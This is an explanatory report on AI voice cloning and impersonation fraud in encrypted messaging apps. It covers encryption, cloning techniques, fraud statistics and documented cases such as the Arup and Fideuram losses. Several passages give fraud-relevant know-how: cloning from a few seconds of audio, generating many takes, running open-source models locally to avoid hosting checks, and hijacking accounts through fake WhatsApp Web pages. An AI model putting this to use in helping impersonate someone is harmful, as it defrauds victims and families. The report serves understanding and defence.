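# AI voice cloning and impersonation fraud in end-to-end encrypted messaging

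## What encryption hides and how impersonation works inside it

Impersonation fraud means getting money or access to an account by posing as someone the victim trusts, such as a daughter, a finance director or a police officer. Fraudsters have long done this by letter and telephone. Much private conversation now takes place in apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, which use end-to-end encryption so that only the devices in a conversation, not the service that carries it, can read the messages. Generative AI can now use a recording of someone to produce a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like that person.

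An email provider can scan incoming mail for signs of fraud because it holds the text, but the operator of an encrypted app has no text or audio to scan. Any check on content therefore has to happen on the phones at either end, at the company whose AI model produces the fake voice, or through the people in the conversation.

### One message from sender to recipient

Suppose Katie sends her mother, Helen, a WhatsApp message saying she will be home by eight. When each of them installed the app, her phone created a private key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key, which WhatsApp's server gives to anyone who wants to message that account. Katie's phone uses Helen's public key and its own keys to scramble the text before sending it. The server uses the delivery label to find Helen's phone and forwards the scrambled message, or stores it until her phone is online. Helen's phone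 then uses its private key to turn the message back into text.

According to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*, all encryption and decryption takes place on users' devices, and the keys change with every message. Photos, voice notes and calls get the same protection, so WhatsApp cannot read chats or listen to calls. But some businesses let Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, store or answer their customers' messages, and WhatsApp does not count those chats as end-to-end encrypted. Payments are not end-to-end encrypted either, because banks need information about a transfer to process it. In *Messaging Encryption Has Come a Long Way, but Falls Short*, Ristić (2026) points out that Apple does not encrypt phone backups by default, so it can access the iMessage chats in them, and that WhatsApp has the same problem on iPhones.

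The service does see metadata, including which accounts are in contact, when and how often, and could hardly deliver messages without it. Mozilla's *WhatsApp Privacy Review* also mentions the phone a person uses and when they are usually online. Ristić considers the concentration of metadata in a few companies a substantial privacy problem. The same data can help against fraud, because a day-old account that has contacted four hundred strangers looks odd whatever its messages contain. The service also receives anything users choose to send it, such as when Helen reports a suspicious chat.

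An impersonator does not need to break any of this encryption, so the cryptographic findings of late 2026 have little bearing on this kind of fraud. After those findings, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) told users in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* to keep their software up to date.

### Which apps encrypt by default

WhatsApp and Signal encrypt personal chats end to end by default. Digital Tattoo's *texting apps*, a University of British Columbia guide, lists both as encrypted in 2026. Facebook Messenger has also encrypted personal chats by default since late 2023, according to the privacy site Techlore. Apple's iMessage has always done so between Apple devices. Google Messages has offered end-to-end encryption between Android phones for years, according to Weber (2026), writing for Google in *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today*.

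Texts between iPhones and Android phones increasingly travel by RCS (Rich Communication Services), the replacement for SMS. Apple announced end-to-end encryption for these conversations on 11 May in *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026). It is on by default, but the mobile carrier must support it, according to Klosowski's *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats* (2026). A lock icon shows users which chats are encrypted. Plain SMS and ordinary phone calls have no end-to-end encryption.

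Telegram uses end-to-end encryption for only some communications. According to its *FAQ for the Technically Inclined*, these are voice and video calls and "Secret Chats", which users must start deliberately. Ordinary chats are encrypted between the phone and Telegram's server. Telegram therefore cannot hear a cloned voice on a call, but it can read the ordinary chat that led up to the call.

Instagram withdrew its optional encrypted chats on 8 May 2026, according to CADE's *Instagram ended support for encrypted chats in May 2026*. Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram* reports that Meta said it did so because few people had turned the feature on, and that it pointed those who wanted encryption to WhatsApp.

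This uneven coverage gives fraudsters a reason to move a victim from SMS, email or social media into an encrypted app (a channel switch). A carrier or platform may be able to inspect what the fraudster writes before the switch, but afterwards only the two phones hold the readable text.

### How software clones a voice

The phrase "voice cloning" probably comes from medicine. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) traces it to researchers who made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. Cloning a voice begins with a reference recording of the target, such as a voicemail greeting or a few sentences from a social media video.

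Software then derives a representation of the speaker from the recording. One kind is a speaker embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network trained to tell many speakers apart. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an embedding is not a vocal fingerprint, because the same person's embeddings shift with microphone, speaking style and age, and those of different people can overlap. Many newer text-to-speech systems use the clip itself instead of a separate embedding, often converting it into a sequence of codes for short stretches of sound.

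In the last step, a model generates new speech. King's main example is VALL-E, which was trained on 50,000 hours of recorded speech. VALL-E takes the text to be spoken and about three seconds of the target's voice, then predicts a sequence of coded sounds one at a time, much as a chatbot predicts words. A final component converts the codes into audio. The model can imitate a new voice from the clip alone, without retraining.

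King observes that representations drawn from very short clips capture the physical qualities of a voice much better than the speaker's accent or rhythm. VALL-E's demonstration samples failed to reproduce Scottish accents, and King suspects the model can produce only voices close to those in its training data. A clone may therefore match a person's timbre but not their way of speaking, and a relative is presumably better able than a stranger to notice the difference.

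Three seconds is a common clip length in current research, and several papers from 2026 measured what a longer recording adds:

- In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), an automatic score for similarity to the target dropped sharply for clips under two seconds and stopped improving at about four.
- Listeners in the tests for *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) rated similarity at 3.87 with a two-second clip, 4.02 with six seconds and 4.03 with eight, on a scale that conventionally runs to five.
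- *RSE-TTS* (2026) reports a longer climb. Across 30 speakers, its automatic similarity score rose from 0.378 with three seconds of speech to 0.569 with twenty-four. The short-clip figure is probably flattering, since one part of the speaker information came from the full twenty-four seconds in every test.

A few seconds of usable speech are therefore enough to produce a likeness of a voice, and in some systems half a minute produces a closer one. These scores measure how closely the clone resembles a recording, which is an easier test than convincing a close relative of the speaker.

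To make a recorded voice note, the fraudster can type the words into text-to-speech software and get an audio file. The models have randomness built in, so the same sentence comes out differently each time, and the fraudster can generate ten versions and send the best. Voice conversion is better suited to a live call, where the fraudster can't redo a sentence before the victim hears it. The fraudster talks, one part of the software extracts the words and discards the speaker's identity, and another part regenerates the words in the target's voice.

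Live conversion has to begin before a sentence ends, so it works from the sound so far, with at most a very short look ahead. King cites two research systems whose developers claim delays of 50 and 71 milliseconds, and considers 50 milliseconds low enough for conversation. Working this quickly reduces fidelity, because the software can do little more than copy the rhythm and intonation of the input. The output therefore has the target's voice but keeps largely the fraudster's phrasing.

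### The right key, the right account, the right person

Padlocks, security codes, profile photos and familiar voices all reassure users, but they relate to different questions. When Helen looks at a chat with Katie's name at the top, she might want to know whether the encryption key is correct, whether the account is Katie's, or whether the person using it is Katie.

Comparing encryption keys lets two people check whether someone is intercepting messages between their phones. WhatsApp gives each chat a 60-digit code for this check. If the code is the same on both phones, nobody is intercepting the conversation between them, but the match doesn't show a user who owns the other phone.

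The right account is the one Katie has used for years, but anyone can set up another with her name and photo. Signal warns in its safety guidance that it "does not verify profile names or identities," and advises users to look for the icon that marks someone saved in the phone's contact list.

Even when the key and the account are both Katie's, someone else may be typing, and encryption cannot detect this. On a call, people have usually relied on recognizing the voice, and voice cloning exploits that habit. As Yang and colleagues observe, a voice can sound convincingly like someone without having come from that person.

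### Three attacks

In **new-account impersonation**, the fraudster writes or calls from an unfamiliar account and claims to be someone the victim knows. The fraudster explains the new number by saying that their phone was lost or broken.

In **hijacked-account impersonation**, the fraudster takes over the real person's account and writes from it, so the message can arrive in a chat the victim already trusts. One method is to trick the owner into sharing the code that the service texts to confirm a phone number. Signal tells users never to share these codes and offers a registration lock as a second barrier. It also suggests checking the list of linked devices for any the owner does not recognise.

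A **live cloned call** is a real-time voice or video call in which the caller's voice or face is synthetic. It can come from a new account or a hijacked one.

| Attack | Right key? | Right account? | Right person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-account impersonation | Yes, for the fraudster's own account | No | No |
| Hijacked-account impersonation | Yes, for the device the fraudster now uses, though the security code may have changed | Yes | No |
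| Live cloned call | Yes, for whichever account places the call | Depends on the account | No, despite the familiar voice or face |

Two kinds of fraud recur throughout the evidence. In a family-emergency scam, which the FBI calls a distress scam, someone posing as a relative in trouble asks for money immediately. In business email compromise, someone posing as a manager or supplier gets a company to send money. The term is used even when the request comes by chat or call. Either fraud can use any of the three attacks.

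### A family-emergency scam, step by step

**Contact.** Helen receives an SMS from an unknown number. The sender claims to be her daughter Katie, says she has broken her phone, and asks Helen to message her on WhatsApp at a temporary number. Helen does so, which completes the channel switch. Her carrier could have blocked the SMS, but WhatsApp has only metadata with which to detect the fraud unless Helen reports the chat. A device-side defence, which is software on the user's phone that examines decrypted messages or calls and warns the user, could still flag the broken-phone story.

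**Claimed identity.** The new account has Katie's photo, and it soon sends a voice note in which she seems to be crying and barely coherent. The fraudster made the recording that morning from a holiday video. Model-side defences, which are controls applied by whoever makes or hosts the AI model, could have been used at that point. The cloning service could have demanded proof of Katie's consent, banned the fraudster's account, or added a watermark to the audio, a hidden signal that software can look for later. A chatbot could have refused to write the script. But King notes that plenty of open-source speech code is available to bad actors, and a fraudster who runs a model on a private computer can avoid a hosting company's checks altogether. Software on Helen's phone might examine the voice note instead, though King warns that every detector labels some genuine speech as fake.

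In the request, the impersonator claims that Katie has injured a cyclist and needs £3,800 for a lawyer by five o'clock, and that her father must not find out. The combination of an unknown account, a deadline, secrecy and money gives software on the device more evidence of fraud than any single earlier message did. This is also the natural point for a verification ritual, a check that people carry out themselves. Helen could ring the number she has always had for Katie, or ask for a word the family agreed on beforehand.

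Helen makes the transfer in her banking app, outside the encrypted chat, so the bank can see the amount and the recipient but not the conversation. If she has arranged for her sister to approve large transfers, her sister can ask questions before the money goes. A company can guard against business email compromise in the same way, by requiring a second employee to approve payments.

The other two attacks remove some of these opportunities. If the fraudster had hijacked Katie's real account, Helen would not have seen an unfamiliar number, and calling back through WhatsApp could have connected her to the fraudster, so she would have had to reach Katie some other way. A live cloned call leaves no voice note to replay or examine later. Detection software would have to work during the call, and Helen would have to decide to hang up on a voice that sounded like her daughter's.

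## What complaint data and surveys show

Most official fraud figures are based on victims' reports. A victim like Helen can tell the police how much she paid and which app she was using, but she can only guess whether software produced her daughter's voice. The FBI publishes a count of complaints that mention AI, and police in Hong Kong and Singapore publish fraud counts by app, but none of them publishes both.

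### American complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. It first counted AI-related losses in its 2025 figures, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). There are therefore no earlier IC3 figures to compare them with.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472 (4.3% of the total). People over 60 filed 3,143 of those complaints and reported $352 million of those losses.

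The average AI-tagged complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints. Investment fraud accounts for most of the difference. It makes up $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-tagged losses, and its average loss is high with or without AI. Without investment fraud, the average is about $14,500 for AI-tagged complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

| Crime type | AI-tagged complaints | AI-tagged losses | All losses of this type | AI-tagged share of losses |
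|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,648.6 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,046.6 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | $2,134.7 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929.3 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $797.9 million | 0.9% |

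Business email compromise complaints involved total losses of $3,046,598,558, of which $30,256,592 came from complaints that mentioned AI. Only 135 complaints, about one in 183, did so. Their average loss was larger ($224,000 against $123,000), but with so few complaints, a handful of very large thefts could produce that gap.

The FBI includes distress (family-emergency) scams in confidence and romance fraud. In its discussion of AI, it reports just over $5 million in losses from distress scams, about 0.6% of all AI-tagged losses, but does not give the number of complaints.

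The FBI lists no crime type for 8,868 AI-tagged complaints totaling $95 million, so the shares in the table may be somewhat too low. The types it does list cover 13,496 complaints and about $799 million.

The FBI also does not count voice cloning separately from other uses of AI. Its examples include chatbot-written emails in the style of a chief executive, fake dating profiles, generated videos of celebrities, and job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews. It counts a fraud that used a chatbot only to correct spelling the same way as one that used a cloned voice.

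### What the AI tag misses and what it wrongly includes

The FBI defines a complaint as "AI Related" if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence." Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and assign details such as the crime type, but the complainant does not have to supply a recording or any other evidence.

The tag therefore misses victims who never suspect AI. Helen might report that a stranger pretended to be her daughter without saying how. AI is even harder to detect in written messages, since a victim has little way of knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

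The FBI believes such omissions are common. It compares $632 million in AI-tagged investment losses with more than $8 billion in total investment losses and concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved." That may be true, but the gap does not show it, because the figures would be the same if the remaining frauds had not involved AI.

Victims can also assume a voice was cloned when it wasn't. If Helen has read about voice cloning, she may mention it because the sobbing voice sounded so much like Katie's. But a person can fake sobbing without any software, and a frightened parent may imagine the resemblance. Experiments confirm that listening is a poor way to tell whether a voice is cloned.

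Investment fraud creates another kind of false match. Someone who put money into a bogus "AI trading" fund would naturally mention AI in a complaint, and the FBI's definition would cover that complaint even if the fraudsters used no AI. The FBI does not report how many such complaints it receives. Because investment fraud accounts for most of the losses in AI-tagged complaints, even a modest proportion of these cases would change the total.

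The tag alone is weak evidence of how often fraudsters used AI, as a calculation with invented rates shows. IC3 received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, of which 135 mentioned AI. Suppose that fraudsters used AI in 5% of them, or 1,238 cases, and that one victim in ten noticed and mentioned it, giving 124 correct mentions. If 0.05% of victims in the other cases mentioned AI by mistake, the total would be about 136.

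If fraudsters instead used AI in only 0.4% of the cases, or 99, every victim noticed, and 0.15% of the others mentioned AI by mistake, the total would again be about 136. The observed count therefore fits both scenarios, even though one has more than twelve times as many AI cases as the other. Narrowing the range would require independently checking a sample of complaints, but live calls often leave no evidence to check.

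### Hijacked accounts in Hong Kong

Hong Kong police recorded 2,020 cases of hijacked messaging accounts from January to July 2026, up 154% from the same months of 2025, with losses of HK$150 million (about US$19 million), according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. WhatsApp, which is end-to-end encrypted, accounted for 99% of the 2026 cases.

The mean loss was about HK$74,000, but two large frauds raised it substantially. A financial manager lost HK$12.2 million by following instructions from a supervisor's hijacked account, and a businessman lost over HK$10 million after a fake voice message imitated his father. These two frauds were 0.1% of the cases but made up at least HK$22.2 million, or about 15%, of the losses. The mean for the other 2,018 cases was at most about HK$63,000.

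The Standard does not say that the fake message from the father came from a hijacked account. If police counted that fraud in another category, only the financial manager's loss should be excluded, which leaves a mean of about HK$68,000 for the remaining cases.

Even the lower figure is probably well above what a typical victim lost, because a few very large losses can pull the mean far above the median. The Hong Kong figures don't include a median, but the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) does. Across all scams in Singapore in the first half of 2026, the median loss was S$1,350, while the mean works out at about S$24,400.

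Most of the Hong Kong hijackings began with phishing messages that posed as WhatsApp's service centre and threatened to suspend the account. The victim followed a link and entered a phone number and verification code, which gave the fraudster control without the need for a voice clone. Superintendent Rachel Hui said that scammers then study the chat history to copy the owner's style, and that some make realistic voice messages with deepfake technology. The police did not say how many used deepfakes.

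The totals are therefore fairly good evidence of how common hijacked-account impersonation has become, though some of the 154% rise could come from victims reporting more often. They are much weaker evidence about the use of AI, because a fraudster who has months of someone's messages to imitate may not need it.

### Fraud by platform

Singapore's police publish the most detailed official figures by platform. Messaging platforms were the most common means of contact in the first half of 2026, with 4,636 scam cases, or 27.6% of the total. Social media accounted for 26.7% and phone calls for 9.7%. Cases that began with a phone call fell by 49.1% from a year earlier, while messaging cases fell by 2.0%.

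Within messaging, cases fell by 6.6% on WhatsApp, 2.1% on Telegram and 33.0% on WeChat. Since all three fell by more than the messaging total, cases on other services must have risen. The police say fake courier messages continue to appear on Apple's iMessage. The messaging total also includes Telegram's ordinary chats, which are not end-to-end encrypted, so it does not measure fraud in encrypted chats alone.

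Two of the Singapore categories resemble attacks described earlier. In 391 cases, scammers used a compromised WhatsApp account to approach the owner's contacts, often with a story about an emergency loan or a failed bank transfer. These cases made up two-thirds of the category the police call social media impersonation scams. Victims across the category lost S$3.9 million, including about S$2.1 million in a single case.

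Fake friend call scams resemble voice impersonation from a new account. Cases fell from 1,052 to 353, and losses fell from S$3.0 million to S$818,000. The drop is evidence against the idea that cheap voice cloning caused a surge in such calls, but it does not show that cloning was rare. Better call blocking or greater public caution could have outweighed any help that cloning gave the callers.

Business email compromise cases in Singapore, by contrast, rose from 156 to 262, and losses nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million. The police mention email spoofing, compromised accounts and "digital manipulation" as methods but don't give figures for each. In one version of the scam, an employee gets an email from a supposed boss who asks for a mobile number, moves to WhatsApp and then requests gift cards.

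Because of that channel switch, counts based on first contact can understate how much fraud ends up in encrypted apps. The gift-card fraud begins by email, so such a count would record it under email even though the request for money came on WhatsApp. Investment scams often make a similar switch, from an online advertisement to a WhatsApp group. The FBI says cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, typically starts on social media, by text or on a dating app before the fraudster moves the victim to a messaging platform.

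Singapore's 391 cases and Hong Kong's 2,020 are not directly comparable. Hong Kong police count account hijackings, while the Singapore figure covers reports in which a scammer used a compromised account to approach someone else. One hijacked account could lead to several such reports or to none.

British banks use broader categories. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into making the transfer. Losses in 2025 were £576.4 million. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than in the same period of 2025.

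In 2025, 66% of cases began online and accounted for 32% of losses, while 17% began through telecommunications and accounted for 28%. UK Finance does not break down the online figures by app. It warns that victims do not always know where a fraud began. The share of losses whose origin banks could not establish rose from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025.

The UK figures also show that several kinds of impersonation have declined. CEO fraud, in which someone poses as a senior person at the victim's organisation, fell from 461 cases in 2021 to 197 in 2025, with losses of £5.6 million. Impersonation of police or bank staff fell from 29,406 cases to 6,016 over the same period, a fall that UK Finance attributes mainly to public campaigns and warnings during payment.

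The decline in the CEO fraud figures is evidence against a large wave of scams using executives' cloned voices in Britain up to the end of 2025, since such a wave should have left some trace in those figures. It is weaker evidence about scams that impersonate family members, because none of UK Finance's eight fraud types is defined around a relative in trouble, and a payment like Helen's could be counted in a broader category.

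According to the bank Revolut's *Consumer Security and Financial Crime Report FY25*, authorised push payment fraud in 2025 started on WhatsApp for 17% of the customers who fell for it, and on Telegram and Facebook for 21% each. WhatsApp's share in the UK was 22%. Most of this fraud has little to do with posing as someone the victim knows, since 57% of victims had paid for goods or services that were fake or never arrived, and another 22% had fallen for job scams.

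Revolut and UK Finance both campaign for technology companies to take more responsibility for fraud, and UK Finance wants them to contribute financially. Both therefore have an interest in showing that fraud starts on other companies' platforms. Their counts may still be accurate, but this interest is a reason to look closely at how they classify fraud that crossed several services.

In Australia, the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud* combines reports from five sources and gives a 2025 total of 481,523, of which 274,577 involved losses, amounting to A$2.18 billion. Contacts by text message fell from 77,365 to 29,058, while loss reports involving online contact rose by 31.8%, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. This is consistent with fraudsters moving from SMS to internet services, but "online" covers much more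 than encrypted messaging, so these figures can't establish how many moved to encrypted apps.

### Surveys and the problem of knowing

Surveys can reach people who never file a complaint. In a 2025 survey by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, more than a third of adults said fraudsters had targeted them with authorised push payment fraud, most commonly by impersonating a business. Around half of the victims who had not got their money back had not tried to, so some of their losses may never have reached a bank's records. Surveys can also include attempts in which the victim lost nothing, which UK Finance leaves out.

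Most people can say whether they lost money, but they may not be able to tell whether a voice was synthetic. A larger or more representative sample does not solve this problem.

McAfee's often-repeated survey figures on how many people have encountered a voice clone share this weakness, because respondents were judging the voice from memory. A survey with a disinterested sponsor would have the same problem. McAfee also sells security software and benefits commercially when people worry about new kinds of fraud, which is another reason for caution.

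Question wording can add to the error. Asking people whether they have experienced an "AI voice scam" suggests an explanation they might not have thought of themselves. Asking about "you or someone you know" brings in hearsay and lets several respondents report the same incident, so the result is much higher than the share of people who received such a call.

Mistaken answers distort survey results most when the event is rare. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 adults in a survey have had a call from a cloned voice, and 10 of them realised it. If 3% of the other 1,980 wrongly attribute an odd call to AI, they add 59 "yes" answers. The survey's estimate of how many adults had received such a call would be 3.5% when the true figure was 1%, and 59 of the 69 "yes" answers would be wrong.

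Survey researchers would do better to ask respondents about things they can know, such as whether someone called or sent a voice message in a familiar voice, whether the real person later denied making contact, and which app was used. They could then estimate how common voice impersonation is on each app, and estimate the use of AI separately, with its own margin of error.

### The range that remains

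No figure from the FBI, the Hong Kong or Singapore police, UK Finance or Revolut covers frauds that combined AI with an encrypted app. Multiplying percentages from different sources would not give a valid estimate. The FBI's 4.3% is the share of American losses tagged as involving AI, while Singapore's 27.6% is the share of Singaporean cases that involved contact by messaging, so their product of about 1.2% measures neither losses nor cases.

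The multiplication also assumes that AI use and choice of app are unrelated, but the data on investment fraud suggest a link. Investment fraud has the highest AI-tagged share in the table above, and WhatsApp and Telegram together account for 60% of the investment scams that Revolut's customers reported.

The American figures allow a rough range for losses to impersonation involving any kind of AI on any channel. Losses tagged as AI-related in business email compromise, government impersonation and distress scams come to about $42 million. If fraudsters had used AI in every case of business email compromise, government impersonation, and confidence and romance fraud, the total would be about $4.8 billion. Neither total shows how much of the money was lost through encrypted apps. The true figure could even be below $42 million, since some victims may have been wrong about AI.

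The Hong Kong figures show which app was involved, but not how often fraudsters used AI. If police counted the businessman's case among the 2,020 hijackings, between one and all 2,020 could have involved a fake voice, and AI-related losses could be anywhere from just over HK$10 million to the full HK$150 million. Police could narrow these ranges considerably by recording whether the fraudster sent a voice message, made a call or only typed, which victims can usually tell them.

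## Documented cases among families, companies and officials

For some frauds, police, prosecutors and reporters have published details missing from the national totals, such as which app the fraudster used, whether the victim heard a voice, and the reasons for believing that software produced it. Many of the best-documented cases come from Hong Kong and Italy. Most involve far more money than an ordinary family-emergency scam, and several relied on recorded messages rather than live calls.

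### Relatives' voices in Hong Kong

A Hong Kong businessman lost over HK$10 million to fraudsters who hijacked his father's WhatsApp account, according to Wen Wei Po's *騎劫WhatsApp帳戶騙案｜男子遭假父親呃千萬元存款* (2026), which is based on a police Facebook post of 29 July. They posed as him in voice messages to the son, saying the father urgently needed HK$1 million to transfer to a friend. The son thought the voice and manner of speaking were extremely like his father's, and he paid.

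The fraudsters then said the friend needed another HK$2 million, and he paid that too. They kept inventing reasons for him to send money to various bank accounts until he told them his savings account was empty, then stopped replying. He learned they were fraudsters only when the police contacted him.

Some reports mention HK$1 million, which was the opening request, and others HK$10 million, which was the total. Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (2026) gives the same sequence of payments. The headline of TechRadar's *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million* gives the HK$10 million total in US dollars.

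The police listed this loss among their WhatsApp hijacking cases, so it very probably came from one of the 2,020 hijackings they counted from January to July, and the lower mean of about HK$63,000 is the right one for the cases left after removing the two largest.

The evidence that AI was used is weaker than the headlines suggest. In their July post, the police warned only that hijackers may use AI to fake the voices of people close to the victim. The Standard later reported that the son had fallen for a "deepfake voice message", but *Incident 1648* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, still calls the AI voice "purported". Wen Wei Po, the news agency and TechRadar all rely on the same police post, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

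The content of the messages is better evidence. The father is unlikely to have left old recordings asking for HK$1 million for a friend, so the fraudsters probably used a voice clone or a good human mimic rather than just replaying his voice notes. If the father often sent voice notes, his hijacked account could have given the fraudsters far more than a three-second sample, which would help explain why his son recognised the way he spoke as well as the sound of his voice.

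In another Hong Kong case, a scammer used real recordings of a daughter's voice. According to The Standard, a parent followed a phishing link in a fake WhatsApp message and entered a code the scammer supplied, which gave the scammer control of the parent's account. The scammer copied the daughter's old voice messages and deleted her chat history. The scammer then created a new contact with her profile picture and nickname, sent the recordings from it, and asked for HK$200,000.

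This fraud combined two of the attacks described earlier. The scammer hijacked the victim's account and posed as the daughter from a new one. Deleting the old conversation removed the most obvious warning sign, two chats under the same name. Software that detects synthetic speech would not have helped, because every recording was genuine.

The parent lost nothing because a bank employee suggested calling the daughter while the parent was arranging the transfer, and the call exposed the fraud. The suggestion required no knowledge of WhatsApp or voice cloning.

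### An emergency call by ordinary phone

Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, received a call from an unknown number in May 2026. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that a man told her a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying, apologising and saying she was scared.

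Del Mastro followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He eventually told her she would find her daughter at a grocery store. When she didn't, she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

Arshad mentions no messaging app, so this was apparently an ordinary phone call without end-to-end encryption. The cloned voice was probably not generated live. The daughter's voice spoke a few sentences and then cut off, and the man did the rest of the talking. He also ordered Del Mastro not to speak, so she had no chance to ask the voice a question. A short recording made in advance would have been enough.

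The claim that the fraudsters used AI rests on Del Mastro's recognition of the voice. She could have been mistaken, though she remembered hearing specific words as well as crying. The police were still investigating when Arshad wrote.

### Payments by companies and merchants

A merchant trying to buy cryptocurrency mining equipment suffered Hong Kong's largest loss to fraudulent WhatsApp voice messages. Lo reports in *Hongkongers lose HK$200 million to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used* that the merchant was negotiating over WhatsApp in 2025 with what seemed to be a mainland Chinese company, and received voice messages that appeared to come from its financial manager. The merchant followed the instructions and sent about HK$145 million in three transfers of USDT, a cryptocurrency intended to stay worth one US dollar per unit.

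In *認識人工智能及網絡安全風險*, 陳, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, explains how the fraudsters got into the conversation. They placed a fake copy of WhatsApp Web high in search results. On the real page, users scan a QR code with their phones to open their chats on a computer. Someone scanned the code on the fake page and unknowingly gave the fraudsters full access to an account. The fraudsters then found short audio clips in the chat, cloned the voice from them and requested the transfer.

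The inspector's slides do not identify whose account was hijacked, but either the manager's or the merchant's would have helped the fraudsters. They could have used the manager's account to write in the manager's name. If they had the merchant's account, they could have read the terms of the deal, copied the manager's voice notes and set up a fake contact, much as the scammer did with the daughter.

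The merchant paid in cryptocurrency directly to a digital wallet, so the payment was much less likely to involve a bank employee who might suggest a phone call, as one did in the daughter's case.

The financial manager who lost HK$12.2 million in 2026 also received instructions through a hijacked account, this one a supervisor's. The Standard mentions no voice message or other use of AI in that fraud. The manager worked for an investment company, where a supervisor's instruction to move a large sum may not have seemed strange. The loss was larger than the one police attributed to the imitation of the father's voice.

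### The video meeting and its supporting messages

In January 2024, a finance employee at a multinational company in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million after a video meeting with people who seemed to be colleagues. The South China Morning Post names the company as Arup, a British engineering firm. It also reports that employees of a second British multinational were deceived by altered voices and faces, with a loss of about HK$4 million.

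The Arup fraud began when someone claiming to be the chief financial officer in London messaged the employee an invitation to an encrypted virtual meeting. The Standard reports that the supposed officer spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and left in a hurry. The employee then sent the money to five local bank accounts within a week. The fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video meetings with Hong Kong staff to make the story more credible.

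WhatsApp therefore had a supporting role. The Standard does not say which service carried the first message or the group meeting, or whether the WhatsApp account was new or hijacked.

Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan of the police told AFP (2024) that the fraudsters used pre-recorded videos, although news reports often describe this fraud as a live deepfake call. He said everyone in the meeting except the victim was fake, and there was no dialogue between the fake executives and the employee. The fraudsters had taken video and audio of the executives from YouTube and used it to imitate their voices, he said.

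Preparing the footage beforehand made the fraud technically easier, because the fraudsters could check it before using it. It also left them unable to answer questions about recent shared events, but a police inspector quoted in The Standard thought that subordinates generally don't interrupt their bosses.

Arshad writes that the employee first suspected phishing but set those doubts aside because the people in the meeting looked and sounded like familiar colleagues. The money was already gone when the fraud came to light, which, according to the Macao Judiciary Police, happened only when employees contacted headquarters.

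### Fideuram and two other Italian banks

In February 2026 Fideuram, a private bank in the Intesa Sanpaolo group, sent about €95 million abroad on the instructions of its chairman, Paolo Molesini. The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the fraud on 25 September. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) also covered it, citing its own sources.

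Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), following Corriere's reconstruction, reports that Molesini received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo. The sender asked for urgent transfers of nearly €100 million to secure an international deal and alluded to technical problems that prevented Intesa from paying directly. The sum was plausible for a bank that manages about €450 billion.

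Molesini then got a phone call from someone claiming to be Paolo Nastasi, head of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy, who offered to act as an intermediary. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and thought the voice was his. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then gave details of the companies and accounts to pay. Molesini asked Fideuram's finance director to start the transfers, and most of the money went to China and Hong Kong.

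Neither Il Post nor il Giornale, another Italian newspaper, specifies whether the message came from a new account or from Messina's own. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that the fraudsters did not need to break into any computer system, which makes a new account more likely but doesn't prove it.

Having the finance director as a second person in the payment process did not stop the fraud, because the order to pay came from the real chairman. A second employee can catch this kind of deception only by checking the original request as well as the identity of the colleague who passes it on.

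Fideuram's internal controls triggered an alert after the money had left. A Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, and a Milan judge ordered the seizure of another €13 million in Portugal. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts the total recovered at €59 million. The other €36 million had already been converted into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors are investigating a 48-year-old Israeli man. Molesini, who resigned in March for what the bank called personal reasons, is not a suspect.

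The claim that the fraudsters cloned Nastasi's voice is based on Molesini recognising it and the real Nastasi knowing nothing about the call. Corriere's reconstruction attributes the voice to AI, but neither il Giornale nor Il Post mentions a recording of the call or an analysis of one.

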